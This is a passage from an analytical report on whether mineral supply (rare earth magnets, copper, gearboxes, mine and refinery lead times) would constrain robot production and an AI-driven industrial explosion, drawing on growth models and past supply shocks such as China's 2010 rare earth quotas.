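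New magnet materials could avoid some of these penalties. The IEA lists NdFeB magnets with little or no heavy rare earth as suitable for robots and already between pilot and commercial production. They would remove most of the dependence on dysprosium but not on NdPr. Iron nitride needs neither, and Niron Magnetics is building a factory in Minnesota to produce it. In theory, iron nitride could approach the strength of NdFeB, but it tolerates heat poorly, and nobody has yet shown that it lasts in use or that factories can make it in bulk.

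### Gearboxes or magnets first?

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids current world output of each component could support if all of it went to robots. They did not publish a figure for magnets, so the last two rows below add the rare earth limits on the same basis.

| Component or material | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
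| Strain-wave gearboxes | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Heavy rare earths | 83 million |
| NdPr | 95 million |

Worldwide, gearboxes are by far the tightest limit on robot production. Their production is also easier to expand than most precision manufacturing, because it works to tolerances of micrometres and doesn't need the clean rooms used in chipmaking. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million, if useful robots caused a sudden surge in demand. Even 15 million robots would need only 16% of 2024 NdPr supply and 18% of the heavy rare earths. The analysis assumes that people still run the factories, so it does not describe an automated economy.

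Analysts disagree about gearboxes. McKinsey considers strain-wave gearboxes the most exposed type, because few companies make them and new production lines take a long time to qualify, and thinks cycloidal ones are easier to scale. Denain and Rivière find that cycloidal gearboxes are the more constrained type at current output. The two estimates may differ partly because robots vary so much in how many of each type they use. Very dexterous hands could at least triple the number of gearboxes per robot. Alden and Amelia Michael argue that precision gearboxes are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers.

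McKinsey rates magnets as a high risk and motors as a low one. Many companies can build motors, but nearly all of them depend on China for the magnets. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* describes gearboxes as the bottleneck but magnets as the harder dependency, because an actuator assembled in Germany still needs a magnet made from metal refined in China.

A company outside China can therefore run out of magnets and have to stop production long before there is a global shortage. The 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 needed only about 15 tonnes of NdPr and less than a tonne of dysprosium. Yet McKinsey notes that Musk said magnet supply had held up production of Optimus. With quantities this small, the cause cannot have been a lack of metal, but it could have been a delayed export licence. The small quantities also make it practical for a robot maker to hold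 a reserve. The magnets for 500,000 robots, as many as current gearbox output allows, weigh about 1,600 tonnes and contain 28 tonnes of dysprosium.

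## How long mines and refineries take to open

A new mine takes an average of 16 years to go from discovery to first production, according to S&P Global's yearly study, the most widely quoted record of mine lead times. The latest edition, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), averages the lead times of 232 mines. The 203 that have opened took an average of 14 years. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but have not opened, and S&P Global expects them to take an average of nearly 30 years.

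Most of the average time to open a mine passes before construction starts, so the average is a poor guide to how fast supply could grow from deposits that companies already know about.

### Where the years go

The most detailed breakdown is in Manalo (2023), which covers 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, all on deposits found since 1980. The mines took 15.7 years on average to open, ranging from six to 32. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) divides the total time into three stages.

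| Metal (number of mines) | Exploration and studies (years) | Decision to build (years) | Construction (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

In the first stage, a company drills to map the ore, tests ways of processing it, and writes a series of engineering and economic studies. Lenders rely on the last of these, the feasibility study. The owner then seeks funding and construction permits. Construction takes only about 15% of the total time.

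The table has no column for permits because companies apply for them during the other stages. Estimates of how long US permitting takes vary widely. A 2015 report for the National Mining Association, the American industry's lobby group, gave seven to ten years, but Resources for the Future's *Onshoring the Mineral Supply Chain* finds that the report offered no evidence for that estimate. The Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, estimated about two years, and environmental impact statements take less than five years on average. A federal working group concluded in 2023 that most of the delay came from lawsuits and from companies submitting incomplete plans.

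Difficulty raising money can delay a mine for years. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years to open. Twelve of those years came after the feasibility studies, while the project changed hands several times and its owners struggled to raise capital.

### What the averages leave out

S&P Global finds that the average time from discovery to opening rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2023 (Manalo, 2024). Most of the increase came early. Crux Investor's *17.9-Year Discovery-to-Mine Timeline Leaves Little New Supply Before 2030* (2026) gives S&P Global's average for 2010 to 2014 as 16.4 years.

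Comparisons with the 1990s are much less reliable. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, reports that recent mines took nearly three times as long to open as those that opened in that decade. But the 2026 sample includes only deposits found in 1990 or later, so a mine that opened in 1995 could be included only if it took five years or less. If the 2025 sample had a similar cut-off, much of the apparent increase comes from how S&P Global chose the mines.

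How countries rank also depends on which mines are counted. Among mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, the three American ones took an average of 13 years, less than those in Australia (15) or Canada (16). Bonakdarpour and colleagues added mines that had not yet opened, assuming a 2030 start where the owner gave no date. The American average rose to 29 years, the second longest after Zambia's 34, while Canada's was 27 and Australia's 20. Ghana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Laos took roughly 10 to 15 years, according to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*. Ten of the 13 American mines in the larger sample had not opened, and unopened mines tend to be slow ones because the quick ones have already opened. The National Mining Association helped pay for the study, though S&P Global says the association supplied no data.

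A long lead time can also reflect weak demand. Geologists found the Lithium Nevada deposit in 1978, and 46 years later it had not produced any lithium. The world used little lithium for most of that period. Once carmakers wanted it for batteries, General Motors invested $650 million in the project in 2023, and the US government agreed to lend $2.3 billion in 2024.

The records also look too favourable because they leave out deposits that never become mines, and S&P Global removes projects that fail. It dropped the Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador from its list after the government revoked the project's environmental licence in October 2025, four months after issuing it. The sample also provides little information about the metals in robots. More than half of the 127 mines produce gold, none is listed under rare earths, and gallium has no mines of its own.

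### Expansions and restarts

Much new supply comes from mines that already exist, and S&P Global leaves out satellite mines that use a neighbour's infrastructure. An expansion starts with a known deposit, a working mill, roads and power lines, but it may still need permits. Stutt (2026) reports in *Newmont’s Red Chris underground expansion gets regulatory green light* that Newmont's Red Chris mine in British Columbia got approval in June 2026 to change from an open pit to block caving. In block caving, miners undercut the ore so that it collapses under its own weight.

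Reopening a mine can be faster still. Mountain Pass in California, the only large rare earth mine in the United States, shut in 2015 after its owner went bankrupt. New owners bought it in mid-2017 and were producing concentrate again by early 2018.

A finished mine can still close if it loses government or local support. According to S&P Global (2026), Cobre Panamá closed after billions of dollars of investment because of shifting government policy and local opposition, taking 300,000 tonnes of copper a year off the market. That is enough copper for nearly eight gigawatts of AI data centres.

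### Refineries and magnet plants

A refinery's lead time starts with the decision to build, since it doesn't require discovering a deposit. The Australian company Iluka decided in 2022 to build a rare earth refinery at Eneabba and expects to start it up in 2027. Magnet plants can be quicker. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company with long experience in magnet materials, began building one in Estonia in 2023 and opened it in September 2025.

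Equipment causes much of the delay. The IEA estimates that machines for making rare earth metal, alloy and magnets cost five to 12 times as much from suppliers outside China and often take two to three times as long to arrive. Those suppliers mostly build furnaces and presses for other industries and have to resize them for rare earths. The IEA says that getting the equipment can take several years, and that plants refining gallium to very high purity have a similar problem because they depend on one or two specialised suppliers.

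Newcomers need some knowledge that they cannot buy. Engineers separating rare earths have to know how each element divides between acid and solvent for their particular ore, and there is little data on this outside China. Magnet makers learn by trial and error how to heat the pressed powder and cut the finished blocks quickly without waste.

Hiring experienced people would help, but few are available. American universities produced only 312 mining engineers in 2023, while the largest minerals engineering programme in China has about 1,500 students. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in October 2025 China also banned skilled nationals and proprietary technology from leaving for foreign projects. At the end of that month, China agreed to suspend its export restrictions for a year.

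Refineries and magnet plants take less time to build than mines, but companies outside China have planned less capacity for them. By the IEA's count, existing and announced projects outside China would account for about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths from mines in 2035, under 40,000 from refineries, and 18,000 in metals, alloys and magnets. Those 18,000 tonnes would be enough for about 18 million humanoid robots a year if carmakers and other buyers used none. Since a magnet plant takes two or three years to build, companies could still close much of this gap before 2035. Cost and the lack of committed customers are more likely to hold them back than time.

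### Fast projects and a slow one

The American magnesium programme of the Second World War shows how fast a government can add metal supply when it puts speed first. Aircraft makers needed the metal, and the government paid for the plants and bought their output. Construction of the Basic Magnesium plant in Nevada began in September 1941, and the plant produced its first metal in August 1942. American output rose from under 6,000 tonnes in 1940 to more than 160,000 in 1943. The Nevada plant used a known ore deposit and a process that a British company was already running.

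Indonesia has built nickel plants almost as quickly in peacetime. The Huayue plant at Morowali, which dissolves nickel ore in hot acid under pressure, went from the start of construction in early 2020 to first output in late 2021. Goro in New Caledonia uses the same basic process but took 28 years from discovery to production, with funding problems, changes of owner and local protests. Goro's figure includes the years before construction, so the two are not directly comparable, but Morowali did have advantages. Chinese firms supplied the money and engineers, an industrial park already had a port and power, and the government had banned exports of raw ore to attract such plants. Building quickly may also have harmed the environment. Resources for the Future cites reports that many plants of this type dump their waste in the sea.

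One recent emergency project is the expansion of heavy rare earth separation at Mountain Pass. In July 2025, three months after China restricted exports of heavy rare earths, the US Department of Defense agreed to lend the mine's owner, MP Materials, $150 million for the expansion. S&P Global lists a separation facility at the site as starting up in 2026. But MP Materials already had a mine, a refinery and permits there, and had federal money for planning from 2022.

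Geologists found the rich Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, but the project had none of the other advantages. Part of the land was federal, including Oak Flat, where many Apache worship. The mine will eventually destroy the site. Congress arranged a land swap in 2014, and opponents fought it in court for years, according to *Rio Tinto gains control of Resolution Copper acreage after years-long court fight*.

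The formal environmental review of the Resolution Copper project began in March 2016 and produced a final statement in June 2025 (US Forest Service, *Resolution Copper Project and Land Exchange*). An appeals court then blocked the land swap in August 2025 (US Department of the Interior, *Secretary Burgum Urges Action on Resolution Copper Project After Ninth Circuit Stay*, 2025) and lifted the block in March 2026. The Forest Service signed its approval on 16 March 2026, ten years, to within two days, after the review began (US Forest Service, *Resolution Copper Updates*, 2026).

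Rio Tinto, the lead owner of the Resolution Copper project in Arizona, now has the land and has approved another $144 million of spending, according to *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win* (Jamasmie, 2026). The project still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste, and production may not start until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery. Federal review accounts for only a quarter of that period. The depth of the ore also adds time. The company spent $200 million restoring a shaft from 1971 and deepening it to 2,100 metres, according to *Copper Triangle Strong* (Resolution Copper, 2026).

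The fast projects began with known ore or an existing site, used a process that had worked elsewhere, and had a government that wanted them finished. The Resolution project was delayed by disputes over who owned the land and whether anyone should mine it, and more workers would have done little to settle those sooner.

### The copper gap in 2035

Mines take so long to open that most of those producing copper in 2035 will be on deposits that companies have already found. The IEA expects a 25% copper shortfall that year, down from the roughly 30% it forecast in 2025, because projects have advanced, particularly in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zambia has the longest average lead time in S&P Global's record, which shows that a country where mines open slowly can still add supply soon if its projects began early enough.

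Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025. Spending on battery metals fell by over 20%, while copper companies spent 8% more. Exploration budgets fell by more than 10% overall but held steady for copper. Cuts in exploration would mostly affect supply in the 2040s.

S&P Global expects a gap of similar size in 2040, with demand of 42.4 million tonnes and a shortfall of 10.1 million, even if companies build projects that are now only speculative. Closing that gap would take about 34 mines the size of Cobre Panamá. Either shortfall would push up the price until some users switched to aluminium or cut back, and scrap dealers and miners supplied more, so neither forecast means that a quarter of buyers will find no copper.

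### Which stages could AI and robots shorten?

Robots that halved construction time would cut the average lead time from 15.7 years to about 14.5. But a deposit that already has permits and funding only needs to be built, so its remaining wait would be halved. Automation would therefore speed up the first wave of new mines much more than later ones, unless it also shortened exploration and studies.

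Companies drill in rounds partly to save money, because they can use the results of each round to decide whether to pay for the next. If robots made drilling cheap, a company could drill a whole deposit at once, and AI could analyse the samples and draft the engineering studies as results came in. AI may also help find deposits. More complete mining plans would remove one of the two main delays that the federal working group identified. But some measurements cannot be sped up. A study of a river's flow or of migrating animals has to cover the seasons, and a laboratory test of how acid leaches metal from ore can run for months.

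AI could help officials read a permit application in days, but courts, legislatures and the communities whose consent is needed would still set their own pace. The Tampakan copper deposit in the Philippines, found in 1992, was subject to a provincial ban on open-pit mining for 12 years. A government can change such laws or override objections, as wartime governments did, but Resources for the Future warns that skipping consultation tends to bring lawsuits and conflict, so the project may take just as long.

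Mines would probably be easier to finance if they were faster to build. Investors hesitate partly because prices can collapse before a mine opens. Jervois spent about $150 million on a cobalt mine in Idaho, then had to idle it when the price fell in 2023. A mine that took six months to build would carry less of this risk. High demand in an automated economy would make lenders more willing still, though they would also have to worry about rival mines opening just as fast.

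Robots could work day and night and build a mine's mill, road and power line at the same time. They would speed up a deep shaft less, because only a few machines fit at the bottom and each stretch has to be blasted, cleared and lined before the next one can start. Open pits do not have these limits, so they would gain more from extra labour.

At refineries, AI could make up for some of the missing expertise by learning from plant data and adjusting the process continuously. Robots could build the furnaces and presses that few firms outside China now supply, once someone had a good design. Customers would still want to see that a magnet keeps its strength after long use in a hot motor.

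No one has yet opened a large mine or refinery mainly with robot labour, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. The Nevada magnesium plant took eleven months with the machinery of 1941. A robot workforce should be able to open a refinery that quickly if the process is proven and the government is determined to remove obstacles, but a deep mine like Resolution would take longer.

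## Growth models: would minerals slow an automated economy?

Whether minerals would slow an automated economy depends on how fast the rest of it could grow. Building a refinery in eleven months would be quick by today's standards, but an automated economy might nearly double in size in that time.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that growth could be very fast. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

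In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that robot factories could double in number about once a year. The first estimate starts with American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. If they made only more factories, their capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. The second starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Factories take longer to build, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour reduces it to about one. Both estimates assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvested only 20%, as it does today, each doubling would take five times as long, as one of the two researchers acknowledged in the online discussion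 of their work.

### Binder's input-output model

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, the column for aluminium smelting lists the electricity, ore and machine work that smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they produce. Binder uses the American table for 2017, which he divides into 398 sectors. He adds data on how much machinery and building space each sector needs, and how quickly these wear out.

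From these data he calculates a maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. Suppose an economy has $100 of machines and makes $150 of goods a year. If it uses up $70 of the goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out machines, it has $70 left for new machines and can grow at a rate of 0.7 a year. Binder solves the same problem for all sectors at once:

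x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A is the materials a sector uses up, D is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B is the buildings and machines it must own. Binder solves for the only mix of sectors that lets them all keep growing together at the highest possible rate, and for that rate, g.

The table shows how g changes as he adds costs and delays. Each row includes the costs and delays from the rows above it. The table assumes "emergency" use of plant, in which factories run day and night and stop only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The rates compound continuously, so at 0.59 a year output grows by 80% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years.

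| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume some of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The largest assumption is that robots and AI can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction. Binder prices a robot at $30,000, the bottom of McKinsey's range for a humanoid's parts alone, and assumes it replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and output still doubles in 1.5 years.

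Binder's estimate is probably too low because it assumes no new technology. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices and other things that only human workers need, allows cheaper buildings and machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. The growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effect of poorer ore at those rates.

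The 1.2-year figure also assumes that the economy already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17% of output in that mix but only 1% in the United States today, and basic metals make up 6.7% compared with 0.6%. Building up those industries would take several years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, because power plants need so much capital, and another two years to double again.

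These figures describe what would be physically possible. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### What happens as ore gets poorer

Miners generally extract the richest ore first, so a growing economy has to turn to poorer deposits. A mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock to get a tonne of copper from ore half as rich. Binder therefore assumes that the energy and equipment needed per tonne of metal are inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of metal it contains.

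He cites a study of 34 metals which found that costs rise more slowly than one over the ore grade when smelting is included, because smelters receive concentrate of a standard quality whatever the grade of the original ore. Another study he cites found that the costs of mining and milling alone rise faster than one over the grade, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

Copper is the bulk metal most affected. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, nearly all of it still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Binder assumes doubling the economy would take roughly as much copper again. The table uses his ore grades, and its tonnages of new copper and rock follow from his assumptions if mills recover all the copper in the ore.

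| Size of economy | New copper needed (billion tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Rock per tonne of copper (tonnes) | Equipment per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | None | 0.49% | 204 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.37% | 270 | 1.3 |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 0.25% | 400 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 0.15% | 667 | 3.3 |

Binder puts similar factors for other metals into the model and finds that depletion lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, which adds about eight days to each doubling. The effect is small because metal mining uses so little of the economy's capital. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only to 0.75. Oil and gas matter far more, since a fivefold rise in the equipment needed to extract them would cut growth to 0.58. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold.

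The copper estimate is well supported only for the first doubling. Copper reserves are about 980 million tonnes, enough to double the amount in use. But a fivefold economy would need more than the 2.1 billion tonnes in all the deposits geologists have identified, and a tenfold economy would need more than the 5 to 6 billion tonnes they think exist, including undiscovered deposits. The main study of how much copper lies at each grade covers only about 1.8 billion tonnes, so the factors of 2.0 and 3.3 rely on extrapolating the curve well beyond the data. The estimated copper requirements are probably too high, since much of today's copper is in homes and consumer goods that a fast-growing machine economy would have little reason to copy. But at 0.59 a year, an economy would grow tenfold in about four years, so the problem could still arise soon.

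Costs may also stop rising smoothly. At grades above roughly 0.1%, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the crushed rock. Below that, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and a plant has to break down the rock chemically to free them. Binder cites estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. He acknowledges that his smooth curve probably no longer holds once the economy is ten times its current size and the grade falls to about 0.15%.

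Aluminium would limit the damage from a copper shortage. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable weighs half as much as a copper one that carries the same current. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper, which Binder considers acceptable for most industrial uses. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, so making the half tonne needed to replace a tonne of copper cable would take about 7.5 megawatt-hours. A copper shortage would therefore increase demand for electricity, the supply of which is already slow to expand in Binder's model.

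### The rare earth balance problem

Dysprosium poses a different problem, known as the balance problem. A mine cannot produce more dysprosium without producing more of all the other rare earths, and buyers will not take unlimited amounts of the cheap ones. Binder thinks an automated economy would mine enough to meet its need for dysprosium and store or throw away the rest. He puts the total at 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium.

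Building 100 million humanoid robots a year would take about 5,700 tonnes of dysprosium, at the midpoint of the earlier estimate. At Binder's ratio, miners would have to produce 285,000 to 570,000 tonnes of rare earths to supply it, compared with world output of about 390,000 tonnes in 2024. An economy able to build that many robots could probably mine that much, but the waste would make dysprosium expensive. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need seven times as much mining equipment per tonne as today, compared with 1.4 times for iron.

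### Metals too small to affect the total

The input-output table measures everything in dollars, which makes it poor at detecting shortages of cheap but essential materials. Gallium is such a small expense that even a hundredfold price increase would hardly change the model's growth rate. But a factory that needs gallium and cannot buy any has to stop production or redesign its product.

The sectors are also broad. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines share one sector, while iron, gold, silver and most other metal ores share another. Rare earth mines have no sector of their own. Binder looks at dysprosium separately, but considers only the cost of mining it, not the separation plants and magnet factories, which are scarcer outside China.

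Binder treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses, which makes this problem worse. In effect, Binder assumes that American industry could use the sector's typical equipment to make any metal that its factories import. American industry cannot yet make heavy rare earths in commercial quantities. The growth rate therefore describes a freely trading world, or a group of countries that can carry out every stage of refining, better than it describes the United States alone.

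A country without those plants could still build them. Magnet plants take two or three years to build today, so a cutoff would delay the country's industrial explosion without permanently lowering its growth rate. But Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The delay could therefore determine which country leads, even if it has little effect on world growth.

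### When mines take years to open

Binder's delays are much shorter than the time it takes to open a mine today. He assumes equipment waits one month on average before it is useful, and buildings wait six months. A building that takes a year to finish has an average wait of about six months because builders add materials gradually over the year. For the faster growth rates in the third part of the series, he gives each industry its own delay, with extra time for mines and smelters to reach full production, but he removes all time spent on regulation.

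Delays hold back a fast-growing economy because they tie up money and materials that could have produced something else in the meantime. Binder accounts for this by multiplying the capital a sector needs by e^(gL), where g is the growth rate, L is the lag and e is about 2.718. The table uses a growth rate of 0.59 a year.

| Lag | What it represents | Capital needed, relative to no lag |
|---|---|---|
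| 0.5 years | Binder's average for buildings | 1.3 times |
| 3 years | A mine that ties up all its capital for three years | 5.9 times |
| 16 years | The average time from discovery to production | 12,600 times |

The last figure, which seems to rule out fast growth, greatly overstates the effect because little capital is tied up while a company explores and applies for permits. Construction takes about 2.3 years for the average mine, so the average wait is a little over one year and the factor is about 2.

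Growth would also slow, which would make the wait less damaging. Binder's results for more expensive mining imply that metal mines hold only about 1.5% of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. By a rough calculation, a three-year lag in metal mines alone would lower growth from 0.59 a year to about 0.56. A 16-year lag would lower it to roughly 0.3, and output would still double about every two and a half years. At that pace, the factor of 12,600 shrinks to about 100.

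Lags matter much more if they affect the whole economy. For that case, Binder gives the formula g = k × e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate, L is the lag in years and k is the growth rate with no lag. If k is 0.79 and everything takes three years to build, growth falls to 0.31. Doubling k to 1.58 then raises growth only to about 0.43, because most of the time is spent waiting. Long lags would therefore hurt the faster economy in the third part of the series more. At growth of 1 to 2 a year, a mine with a three-year lag would need 20 to 400 times as much capital as one with no lag.

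The formula describes an economy that has been growing steadily for a long time, so companies started today's new mines years ago in expectation of today's demand. At the beginning of an industrial explosion, those mines would not have been started. For a stock of 800 million tonnes of copper to grow at a rate of 0.59 a year, mines would have to supply about 470 million tonnes a year, about 20 times their current output. Even if a machine economy copied only part of that stock, existing mines and those under construction would fall far short. Until new mines opened, the economy would have to use scrap, take copper from other buyers, or switch to aluminium.

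How long a shortage of metal slowed the expansion would depend mostly on how long permits took. Known reserves hold enough copper for the first doubling, so companies could skip the search for new deposits, and the four years Binder gives for electricity to double would be long enough to build a mine of average complexity. But if governments and courts took as long over permits as they did for Resolution Copper, the shortage would continue well after the power plants were ready.

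### Has a shortage of materials ever stopped growth?

Davidson and Hadshar say resources could be a bottleneck but think it unlikely. They argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, replaced scarce ones and improved at mining. They see no reason for this to change just as robots become better than people at physical work.

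The historical record is less reassuring about rapid growth. An economy growing 3% a year grows to about 1.6 times its size in the 16 years it takes to open an average mine, so miners have had time to respond. History is also a better guide to the next tenfold expansion than to a thousandfold one. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years. The commenter thought it would be surprising to hit a resource limit within the next tenfold growth, but not especially surprising within the next thousandfold.

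Another commenter objected that labour, land and capital are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Cheap robots would then push up the price of ore and mining sites, and growth would stall. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace an input when its price rises. When it is low, a shortage of one input limits output even when other inputs are plentiful. One of the note's authors replied that the estimated doubling time already allows for the cost of resources, because it covers machines that mine materials as well as those that build factories. The author also expected new deposits and substitutes to offset rising prices, as they have in the past.

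Binder's model suggests that growth could be fast even without substitutes. Every sector in the model uses its inputs in fixed proportions, yet output could still double in 1.2 years. Needing every input does not stop growth as long as robots can expand the supply of each one. The objection that a scarce input would hold back growth is much stronger for inputs that robots cannot expand quickly, such as mining permits or a metal that only a rival country refines.

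When the discussion turned to mines that take three years to build, the author replied that robots could still double every year if they built more mines at a time. The number of robots would grow eightfold in three years, so the economy would have to start enough mines now to supply eight times as many robots. Binder's formula gives the same factor for annual doubling and a three-year lag. Starting that many mines is affordable while mining is a small part of the economy, but someone has to commit the money three years before the robots exist.

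### Chips might run short first

Some people expect chip factories to hold back growth before mines do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that building a cutting-edge chip factory from scratch takes four to five years, about twice the construction time of an average copper mine. Every robot in Binder's economy needs computing power, so a chip shortage would limit the workforce.

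Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more factories. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of his model. A bottleneck in refined metals produced in small volumes could be hidden in the same way.

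The answer depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that one server costing about $275,000 can replace more than a hundred people, but this figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible values span a factor of 10,000. At his central estimate, data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and chip production would cause a manageable delay. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, chip factories would need a large share of all capital, and their long construction times would slow growth far more than poorer copper ore would.

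## Rare earths in 2010, nickel, cobalt and helium: four supply shocks compared

Growth models assume that producers respond when a material runs short, and actual supply interruptions give a better idea of how fast. This section compares four since 2010: China's limits on rare earth exports, Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's restrictions on cobalt, and the loss of Qatari helium when war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Governments restricted the metals deliberately, while the helium shortage was a side effect of the war.

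### China's rare earth quotas, 2010 to 2015

China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). The government said it wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution.

That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and reports soon followed that China had halted all rare earth shipments to Japan, which the Chinese government denied. Japanese customs records show no obvious pattern of missing shipments, so it is unclear how complete the embargo was. But Japan bought so little rare earth metal that one small ship with some smuggled material could have met a substantial part of its normal demand. Japanese companies believed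 they faced an embargo and acted accordingly. Shipments resumed after the captain went home.

China cut its quota before the collision, so the dispute cannot explain all of the price rise that followed. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* uses a statistical model to separate the effects of the embargo from those of China's quota and pricing policies. It also finds that buyers had done little to diversify their supply beforehand.

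China raised export tariffs on some rare earths in January 2011. By May it had also set quotas on alloys of iron and rare earths, which closed a possible loophole in the earlier limits. Prices peaked in the second half of 2011, at about 10 times their earlier level for terbium and 45 times for cerium. Cerium, one of the cheapest rare earths, probably rose most because the quotas limited weight, which gave exporters a reason to fill them with more valuable elements. By comparison, the oil shock of 1974 roughly quadrupled oil prices.

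The United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. A WTO panel ruled against China in 2014, concluding that the quotas served industrial policy. China dropped the quotas in 2015, by which time prices had been falling for more than three years. It replaced them with export licences, a tool it used again in 2025.

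### Hoarding, then redesign

Stockpiles did little to relieve the shortage at first. Alfaro and colleagues, citing the political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, report that some firms held rare earths but would not release them because they feared that China would not replace what they used. The Japanese company Santoku had stored a year's supply of recyclable grinding waste from magnet making, but its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead of drawing the stock down. Such hoarding adds to demand when supply is tightest.

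Manufacturers also began to use less rare earth metal. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi, Philips and other companies announced work on products with less or none of it, some as early as 2010. By 2013 Hitachi Metals had reduced the dysprosium in its magnets for electric motors. Daesung Electric, a Korean firm, filed a patent for a position sensor that needs no rare earth magnet, and gave the recent price rise as a reason.

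To find out how general this response was, Alfaro and colleagues collected about 30,000 rare earth patents worldwide. They used a language model to pick out those that helped manufacturers use the metals more efficiently or replace them. They then scored each industry's exposure by how much of each element it uses, including through its suppliers, and how hard that element is to replace. They compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010.

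Outside China, an industry one standard deviation (a measure of how widely industries vary) more exposed than average had about 7% more of these patents after the shock. In China, where manufacturers had plenty of rare earths, there was no clear effect. Exports followed a similar pattern. Outside China, the more exposed industry's exports grew about 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018, or roughly 3% in total. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan, and too small to distinguish from zero for the United States alone.

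The researchers also built a trade model. In it, China's restrictions cause considerable losses in other countries if technology stays fixed, but almost all of those losses disappear if companies can innovate.

These results suggest that restricting an input can strengthen the foreign industries that depend on it, but they provide little evidence about the first year or two. A company that stops production for six months and then recovers may look healthy in an average over nine years. The method also compares industries with each other, so it would not detect harm that fell equally on all of them.

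### Why Molycorp went bankrupt and China kept its lead

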